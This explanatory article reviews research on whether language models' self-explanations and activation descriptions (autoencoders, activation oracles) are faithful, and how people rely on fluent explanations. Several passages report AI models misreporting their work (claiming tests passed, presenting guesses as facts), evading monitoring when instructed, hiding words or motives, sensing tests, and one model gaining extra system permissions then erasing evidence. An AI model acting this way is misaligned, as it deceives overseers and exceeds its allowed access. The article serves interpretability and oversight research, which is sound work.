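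These findings concern monitoring for dangerous behavior more than explanation. OpenAI notes that its evidence about Astra comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, which an ordinary user has not done. But if a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, any reasoning it does write is less likely to show how it reached its answer.

Davies and Bearman list three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and each calls for its own test:

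- The model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification. Planted hints can expose this.
- It may need to write the text in order to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can look for this by deleting or altering parts of the reasoning and seeing whether performance suffers as expected.
- It may hide information in the exact wording. If so, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should make the model do worse.

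### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a test that avoids this problem. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer sees the patient's details and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The observer predicts once without the explanation and once with it. If 70% of predictions are right without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have fixed 10 of the 30 errors in every 100, a score of 33%. In symbols, the score is:

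(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about medicine, income, employment, marketing and moral dilemmas, using five other language models as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. The result held when the observers read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

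Explanations can't fix every error, partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and estimated that even a perfect observer would score 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations scored about 35% for both, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 6% to 15% of cases. In one moral dilemma, four men would die if a car continued straight and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. Anyone who relied on that principle would have predicted that it would continue again when the researchers swapped the men and women. Instead, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Claude Opus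 4.5 behaved similarly.

This case wasn't typical, though it looks like a model concealing a bias. In the income questions, changes in education and occupation were most likely to make an explanation misleading, while changes in race, sex and age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh the relevant facts. Scores varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

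The test measures how well an explanation predicts a model's answers, which an explanation can do without accurately describing how the model reached them. Claude's explanation that it adds 37 and 59 by carrying the 1 predicts the correct answer, 96. The true explanation, which involves two processes, predicts the same answer, as does simply assuming that Claude can add. Mayne's scores can therefore help someone predict how a model will treat the next patient, but not understand how the model works.

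### Is a model better at explaining itself than another model?

If an explanation comes from knowledge that only the model itself has, no other model should be able to explain its answers as well. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The scores, in percent, were:

| Model family | Model's own explanations | Other models' explanations |
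|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

In every model family, self-explanations were better than explanations from another model, even a stronger one. But the other model's explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so an observer mostly learns how a capable model would justify the answer.

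The remaining advantage doesn't have to come from introspection. If a model treats age as important to the risk of heart disease, it will tend both to rely on age in its answer and to mention age in its explanation, even if it never examines how it reached the answer. People's explanations of their own choices can be informative for the same reason.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found larger differences after training. They ran experiments on a target model and used the results to train an "explainer", which was either a copy of the target or a different model. The target itself stayed fixed. The explainers learned three tasks:

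- **Describing features.** The explainer receives a pattern of internal activity and has to describe what triggers it, for example "city names".
- **Predicting internal changes.** While the target reads "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to state whether the target's next word changes, and to what.
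- **Predicting the effect of a hint.** The target receives a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer has to state whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The table shows how often explainers got both parts of the answer exactly right, in percent, when the target was the model Qwen3-8B:

| Explainer | Internal changes | Effect of a hint |
|---|---|---|
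| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Without training, the model explained itself very poorly. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that about half the answers changed. After training, it did much better than Llama did with the same training.

In the hint task, however, a copy of Qwen can work out how Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Llama can't do this as well because it would often choose a different answer. The copy's advantage may therefore come from answering like Qwen rather than from observing its own workings.

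The results for describing features support the same conclusion. When the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100 for matching the reference descriptions. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored at most 74.1. So an explainer can have the advantage that Li and colleagues call "privileged access" without being the same model as the target, as long as its internal activity is similar enough.

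### Can training make explanations more faithful?

Training an explainer to predict experiments is different from getting a chatbot to give faithful reasons when a user asks for them. Other researchers have worked directly on the second problem, which is hard because nobody can write the correct explanation in advance. Two models can reach the same conclusion in different ways, so an explanation that is faithful for one may be unfaithful for the other.

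In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built training examples from each model's own behavior. They asked a model to classify a sentence such as "I hate waking up early" as positive or negative. They then hid one word at a time and measured how much less likely the original answer became. They used the word with the largest effect, here "hate", as the explanation.

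They taught the models to give explanations in three styles: name the most important word, blank it out, or edit the sentence so that the answer would flip. An explanation passed the test if removing the word, or making the edit, really did change the model's answer. For the larger of two models, with 13 billion parameters, the pass rates on tweets rose as follows:

| Style | Before training | After training |
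|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Edit the sentence | 30.3% | 59.5% |

The improvement carried over from one style of explanation to another. A model trained only to name the important word also got better at removing or replacing it, which suggests that it had learned more than a format. Training on single words also helped when models could list as many words as they liked, raising the 13-billion-parameter model's pass rate for lists from 23.4% to 43.5%. But the same model's pass rate for edits fell from 24.3% to 19.2% when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

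Most of the rates are still low, partly because the test is strict. In "I hate this awful weather", removing either "hate" or "awful" leaves a negative sentence, so a model could truthfully name "hate" and still fail. Even the explanations that Doi and colleagues constructed for training on tweets passed only 30% to 44% of the time.

Cheah and colleagues showed that a model can detect an influence on its answer and still not mention it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The insertions were either random words or phrases that revealed the user's opinion. With training, the correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66. But when the models explained their answers in ordinary sentences, they were still poor at mentioning the influences they could now identify.

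Cheah and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to reward a model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer, or for leaving out one that hadn't. The correlation between influence and mention then rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions that the models had not trained on. If half the insertions change the answer and the errors are evenly split, a correlation of 0.664 means the explanation is right about the insertion 83% of the time.

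A model might cheat to earn this reward, for instance by copying most of the question into its explanation so that the inserted word is bound to appear. Cheah and colleagues checked for copying and for suspicious changes in length, and concluded that the models weren't relying on such tricks.

But learning to disclose one kind of influence mostly didn't help the models disclose another. Llama became slightly better at disclosing the influence of the user's opinion after training on random words, but training on opinions didn't help it disclose the influence of random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A company would want its chatbot to disclose influences that nobody thought to test for, and these results give little reason to expect that yet.

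### Is a self-explanation just more text?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research argues that asking a model to explain its own answers rests on a misunderstanding. When a user asks for a reason, the model runs again and produces words that suit the request, just as it did for the original answer. An explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, parameters or activations behind that answer. If the model has no access to these while it writes, its explanation can't reflect them. Sarkar calls the resulting text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe.

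The addition case and the untrained Qwen's 8.9% both fit this well. Sarkar also illustrates the harm with the case of New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. The reply came from the same system, so it was not an independent check.

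Sarkar goes too far in concluding that models cannot explain themselves. The argument holds only if a model starts from nothing when it writes an explanation, and current language models don't. They produce each word using numbers they computed for the earlier text, including the question and the answer, so some information about how the answer came about may still be available. The same network also writes both the answer and the explanation, so whatever made it prefer one answer can shape the explanation too. Sarkar treats the explanation as merely another run of the model, but such a run can still be informative.

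The training results partly support this. Cheah's models could not have learned to identify which insertions had changed their answers if they had no access to relevant information. But they didn't mention those influences without further training, so lack of access isn't the only obstacle. A model can have the information and still write a conventional justification, because most explanations in its training data look like that.

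Sarkar's argument is better supported when it concerns mechanisms. Doi's and Cheah's models learned to identify which words mattered, and Li's learned to predict what an experiment would do. No model in these studies was taught to describe a method it had used, such as estimating a sum and finding its last digit separately. A person who asks "how did you get that?" usually wants this kind of description.

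Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, agree with Sarkar's diagnosis but also object to the tests. They give three reasons why changing the input may be a poor way to judge a self-explanation:

- Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a changed answer may be due to chance.
- Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter an answer.
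- A model may ignore the text and rely on what it learned in training, so removing the words it cites may change nothing.

Researchers can account for randomness in a model's answers. Cheah and colleagues turned it off in their models, and Mayne and colleagues estimated how much of the error came from inconsistent answers.

The comma is a harder case. If removing it really changes the answer, then the answer depends on the comma, and an explanation that cites only sensible reasons is incomplete. The test correctly counts such an explanation as unfaithful, but few users would want to read about the comma, except as a warning that the answer is fragile.

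Herrewijnen and colleagues say that an explanation is unfaithful if it credits words that made no difference, but this doesn't follow when several words each support the same answer, as "hate" and "awful" do. Doi's test is open to this criticism. Mayne's is less open to it, because it compares real cases that differ in up to two respects instead of blanking out words.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether an explanation is "actionable", meaning that it helps people make better decisions. For example, a medical chatbot could present the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can judge those arguments without knowing how the model produced them. Sarkar similarly proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself should say it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

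This approach is sensible when the user wants to know whether the answer is right. Someone with a spreadsheet formula from a chatbot mainly needs to know what the formula does, as Sarkar notes. The approach doesn't help a job applicant who suspects that a model rejected them because of their age, because good arguments for the rejection may exist even if age tipped the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and call usefulness "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it". Faithfulness tests are therefore still needed under their proposal, including better versions of the ones they criticize.

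### When a model reports work it didn't do

Claude 3.5 Haiku's imaginary calculator is an example of a simpler failure, in which a model misreports its own actions. This failure matters more now that people give models long programming tasks and often read only the final summary, which might list all the tests as passed when the model never ran them.

Companies now measure how often models summarize their own work dishonestly. Digital Applied (2026) examined Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. In a test of coding work, the rate of dishonest summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The improvement is large, but the test probably uses difficult cases, given how high the older rate is, so neither figure shows how often users encounter the problem.

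According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the same report gives a less favorable account of everyday use, describing recurring failures in 886 real sessions at Anthropic. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A summary that includes such a guess may not falsely claim that the model ran anything, but it still leads the reader to believe that someone checked.

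People can catch false reports of actions more easily than false reports of reasoning. When a model runs a program through a tool, the software around it can record the command and the output. If the log contains no tests, a report that the tests passed is false, and people can establish this without looking inside the network. There is no such log of the model's reasoning, so people can't check a report like "I added the ones and carried the 1" in the same way.

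A model that makes fewer false reports doesn't necessarily reason more openly. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, notes a dramatic fall in misleading claims about the model's own actions. But when the model broke rules, researchers who examined its activations regularly found signs of concealment, even where its written reasoning showed none.

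## Can a language model put internal states into words?

A language model can partly put internal states into words. A model trained to describe a network's activations usually gets the topic right, and it sometimes picks up information that is missing from the network's answers. But many of its specific statements are false, and readers cannot tell which ones from the wording. These descriptions are most useful to researchers as suggestions about what to investigate.

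Companies already use natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, to check new models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer system and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Someone reading the log might have suspected the same thing, so the descriptions add information only if they reflect the activations and aren't just plausible guesses.

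### Describing one neuron at a time

In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 was given passages of text and a record of how strongly one neuron in GPT-2 responded to each word. It then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to, such as "names of months". In a separate step, GPT-4 received only this description and some text, and predicted the neuron's response to each word. The closer the predictions were to the real responses, the higher the description scored.

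A wrong description could fail this test, but a partly wrong one could still score well. For example, if the "months" neuron also responded to surnames, a test text with few surnames wouldn't reveal it. Later studies found that descriptions of single neurons can be unreliable guides to a model's behavior, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* One neuron is also a very small part of a network. A modern language model has thousands of activations per word at each layer, and newer methods try to describe a whole layer at once.

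### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic published the best-known of these methods in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of the same language model:

- The **target** stays as it is. While it reads a text, the researchers record its activation at one layer for one word or piece of a word.
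- The **activation verbaliser** receives this activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- The **activation reconstructor** receives only those paragraphs and tries to compute the original activation from them.

An autoencoder is a system that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Here the compressed version is a piece of English text.

Training has two stages because an ordinary copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. In the first stage, the researchers cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbaliser learns to produce Claude's answers from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the answers.

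In the second stage, which uses no model answers, the verbaliser describes an activation and the reconstructor rebuilds it from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more reward the verbaliser gets. At the same time, the researchers train the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

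FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the real activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average activation over many texts. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. A system that ignored the description and always answered with the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

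Suppose that always guessing the average activation gives a squared error of 0.50, and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7, meaning the squared error fell by 70%. The distance between the rebuilt activation and the original is still about 55% of what it was with the average, because the square root of 0.3 is about 0.55. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the description's sentences are true, or that the description covers 70% of what the model was processing.

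### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The second stage does not compare the description with the text that the target read, so a statement earns reward if it helps the reconstructor, even if it is false. For example, a description of a passage about Korean court records might name a king when the passage names none. That description is false, but the name still steers the reconstructor towards Korean history and so towards roughly the right numbers.

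Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that even a perfect reconstruction score cannot guarantee that a reader will learn the truth from the descriptions. For example, one program could swap the words "Russian" and "Korean" in everything the verbaliser writes, and another could swap them back before the text reaches the reconstructor. The rebuilt activations would be the same, so the score would be too, but anyone who read the swapped text would get the language wrong.

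The proof shows that a private code is possible, but real systems don't seem to rely on one much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the score dropped only a little each time. Translation would probably have disrupted a private code. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in one of two publicly released autoencoders, but descriptions from both did badly in his tests, so the conventions can't be the main problem.

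An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï also discusses, is more worrying in practice. In the first stage, they trained an autoencoder on implausible descriptions instead of sensible ones. After the second stage, it still scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normally trained autoencoder, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

Both percentages are very low, and the difference between them suggests that the descriptions' accuracy depends heavily on the examples Claude wrote. Training for reconstruction did little to correct a bad start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's examples introduce unknown biases. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks whether each claim in a description is true of the activation, rather than relying on one score for the whole description.

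### How often the descriptions are wrong

To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus had read. A substantial share were false. One false claim was that a passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. The passage was about Korean historical records but didn't mention the annals. Most of the other false claims were also related to the text but wrong in the details. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations.

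The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. If reconstruction were a good measure of truth, the rate should have fallen.

The researchers found two signs that a claim is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighboring words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic says its researchers read descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims, and try to confirm their findings by other methods.

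All these checks concern claims about the text. People care more about claims such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be compared with any text. Those claims could be wrong more or less often than the ones that can be checked.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by having a language model reward true statements and penalize false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event where the winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary verbaliser wrote about a "UC Berkeley student organization" and a club at Loyola, both wrong. The verbaliser trained with the extra reward wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement", which is correct but not very informative.

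Applying the reward only briefly at the end of training worked much better. The descriptions contained substantially fewer false claims and were only slightly vaguer. Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training could make descriptions less useful. All their test scores rose sharply during the first 100 rounds, but after that the descriptions became worse at revealing the historical period of a book or the technique behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

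### Editing a description to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the words in a description relate to what the model does next. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

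The researchers rewrote this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned each version into an activation, and the researchers added the difference between the two to Opus's real activation at that point. When the added difference was large enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were garbled.

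Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push might just have made Opus more likely to write it. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt (the background instructions a model receives) rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed the activation to match. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push, even though the edit hadn't added any mention of odd numbers.

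These results show that the reconstructor links words like "rabbit" and "reward" to directions in the activations that affect the output. They are weaker evidence that the original descriptions were right. The reward experiment compared the word swap with a random push. A stricter comparison would make the same swap in text the verbaliser hadn't written. If that worked equally well, the result would reflect what the reconstructor had learned about the words rather than the accuracy of the description. The reward experiment was also fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered Opus's behavior and the effect didn't seem to appear in the public version.

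### Asking questions about activations

A researcher can't control what a natural language autoencoder's description covers. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations, so the researcher can ask about something specific. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make one by further training a copy of the target. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholders and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", but not the text that the target processed. As the oracle processes the placeholders, the researchers add the target's recorded activations to the oracle's own.

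The training consists of about a million examples with known answers, of three kinds:

- questions about instructions given to a chatbot, such as what tone it should use
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- passages in which the oracle has to predict up to 20 words or pieces of words that come before or after the recorded activations.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that conceal information. For one test, researchers had trained models to hint at a word, such as "moon", without writing it. The word doesn't appear in the conversation, so an oracle can't find it by working out what the text said. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the network. In another test, with secret instructions in the prompt, the oracle got 59% right, compared with 52% for the best earlier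 method of this kind. Prompting the model cleverly, without looking inside it, still worked better on one of the three tests of this type.

A question can also cue the oracle to make a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, and it made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They consider such inventions harder to recognize than an autoencoder's. An autoencoder's unprompted mention of Russia is somewhat better evidence than an oracle's yes to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

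### How sure is an oracle?

Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrong and give an answer even when their confidence is low. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a way to tell good answers from bad ones. They ran the secret-word test with 20 possible words on four oracles and collected 6,000 answers for each oracle and method.

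Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 turned out to be useless. With one model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. One of the four oracles answered "100" practically every time.

Asking the same question 20 times, with some randomness, worked much better. In the "blue" example, the right answer came up in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%. The last two columns of the table show how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. All figures are percentages.

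| Model the oracle is built on | Right, free answer | Right, choosing from 20 words | Stated confidence | Agreement over 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 64.6 | 51.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4 | 53.3 | 40.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3 | 55.0 | 53.1 | 88.7 |

The oracles did best when the researchers scored each of the 20 candidate words and took the most likely one. With this method, at least 90% of the most confident half of the answers were right. When the oracles answered freely, almost all their wrong answers were something like "secret" or "password", which were not on the list of candidates. The oracles evidently had more information about the hidden word than their free answers showed.

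Someone looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list. Torrielli and colleagues also cite work by Jakkli and others in which about half of the oracles' free answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. Without a list, repeated sampling can at least show which answers to investigate first.

### A blind spot that comes from training

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the same model it will inspect can backfire. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on these versions and on the original model, and asked each oracle to name the hidden words.

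In the clearest case, the oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model had trouble naming "leaf" but could still name "moon", even when one model was hiding both. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse any request for the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

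The information did reach the oracles, since a simple classifier could identify the hidden word from an oracle's activations far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of the oracle's training from some of its middle layers, the word again became more likely to appear in the answer. Perhaps "leaf" was present in the activations throughout training but never helped to answer a training question, so the oracle learned to leave it out.

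These were artificial secrets in a single small model, so audits of real models may not run into the same problem. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an oracle's failure to report a hidden goal as evidence that the model has none. People who use an oracle trained on the model they are inspecting could at least compare its answers with those of an oracle trained on an earlier version of that model.

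### Is the describer reporting its own knowledge?

A describer is itself a language model that has learned many facts about the world, and its answers may draw on those facts instead of the target's activations. For example, if the target reads a text about the United States, the describer may have to name the country's currency from the activations. The activations may encode "dollar," but they may also encode only "United States," and the describer may add "dollar" from its own training. In that case, the answer would not show whether the target has that information.

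Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues showed that benchmarks for such systems couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. They gave the same kind of model the original text and the question, without any activations. Averaged over six sets of questions, Llama got 64% right, the same as a describer trained to read activations. Ministral got 68% right from the text alone, compared with 61% for the describer.

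The researchers next trained target models on facts about invented people. When the facts matched the origin each person's name suggested, the trained describer identified the country of origin 72% of the time. It had apparently been guessing from the names, because its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when the names and countries were made up.

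In the reverse experiment, the describer had learned about the invented people but the target hadn't. A faithful describer should have had nothing to report, but this one gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so the lowest figure could be mostly luck, but luck doesn't easily explain the highest.

Later oracles do better on this kind of test. In Karvonen and colleagues' own version, which used shuffled facts, oracles for open models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The secret-word tests are stronger evidence, because no method could get more than one word in 20 right without activations, and all four of Torrielli's oracles scored well above that.

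Natural language autoencoders can also find secret words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested them on models that were hiding the word moon, ship or snow. The hidden word appeared in the autoencoders' descriptions at only 14% to 27% of positions in the text, but this shows that they can detect information that the conversation doesn't contain.

Reading a conversation is a more reliable way to learn the facts it contains than reading an autoencoder's description. Denamganaï gave a language model a true account of a conversation along with similar accounts in which one or two claims were false, and asked it to pick the true one. A score of 0 meant the model did no better than it did with a description of some other conversation, and 100 meant it was always right. The model scored 12 for one target and about 25 for another when it used the autoencoder's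 descriptions, and between 92 and 100 when it used the transcript. The descriptions had enough information to identify which conversation they came from, but most of the details were missing or wrong.

Descriptions would be more valuable if they could settle questions that a transcript can't, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer. Researchers ask the same question of self-explanations, and activations haven't yet made it much easier to answer. In Denamganaï's test, a simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing report that a 2026 study by Karvonen and others found no advantage over reading the transcript when predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behavior. They suggest that activations may contain little information of this kind. Denamganaï's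 classifier result suggests that, for hints at least, activations contain some of this information and the verbalisers fail to express it.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions did help when they asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. For almost every way of phrasing the question, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essays. Its activations evidently contained clues that it didn't use when it answered from the essays. But Claude Opus 4.8 read the essays and did much better than Qwen did with either, so a person with access to a stronger model wouldn't have needed the descriptions.

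### From a description to the faulty training data

The best argument for these descriptions is that they can suggest an explanation nobody had thought of. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, Opus replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word probably did not cause the switch, because the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

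Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before Opus used it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Opus seemed to be treating the users as people whose first language wasn't English. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to infer a user's "real" language from slight signs and reply in it. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

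The descriptions helped the researchers find the faulty data, which is what convinced them. Without that data, repeated mentions of Russian would have been weak support for the theory, because a verbaliser might mention Russian for many reasons.

The researchers took a similar approach to a case in which Opus ignored a tool's output. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. To check this, the researchers traced the computation with an attribution graph, the kind of diagram that showed how Claude adds 36 and 59. The graph showed activity for "ends in 91" while Opus was still reading the problem, and this early answer influenced the reply more than the tool's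 output did.

In both cases, the descriptions saved time by narrowing the search. In a controlled test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and asked an AI auditor to discover it without seeing the training data. The auditor failed most of the time even with an autoencoder, but according to Anthropic it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for looking inside the model.

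Descriptions can themselves be evidence when researchers compare many of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how often Opus 4.6 registers that it is being tested without writing that it is. They took descriptions from 50 random points in each conversation and counted the conversation if at least one description referred to a test. According to Anthropic, they counted 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark and less than 1% of real conversations. The count rose when researchers pushed Opus's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed them the other way. Making the test prompts more realistic never raised the count and often lowered it.

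*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these comparisons show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But that state could be less than a suspicion, such as a response to how test questions are usually written. The researchers themselves say that the 26% does not measure how strongly Opus believes anything, and recommend using the count only for comparisons. The count can also miss obvious cases. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer, it wrote that it suspected a test in more cases than the descriptions indicated, partly because the 50 random points rarely fell on the passage where it said so.

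## How do people respond to fluent explanations?

People usually accept a machine's answer more often when it comes with a fluent explanation, even if the answer is wrong. They also tend to feel they understand more, although tests often find no improvement in their understanding. In a few experiments, explanations helped people make better decisions, most clearly on verbal logic questions, where readers could follow the argument themselves.

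### Counting good and bad decisions

People rely on a machine appropriately when they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. In the table of invented counts below, the first number is for people who see only the answers, and the second is for people who also read explanations.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
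| Machine is right | Appropriate: 49 → 58 | Underreliance: 21 → 12 |
| Machine is wrong | Overreliance: 12 → 21 | Appropriate: 18 → 9 |

Acceptance rises from 61 answers to 79, but people make 67 correct decisions either way because they accept nine more right answers and nine more wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to count acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, although a company might report the overall rise as a gain in trust.

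In a 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system, whether or not it was right (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional chatbot. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and made half of the answers wrong. Some responses included an explanation, some had three links to sources, and some had both or neither. The results, in percent, were:

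| Response contains | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
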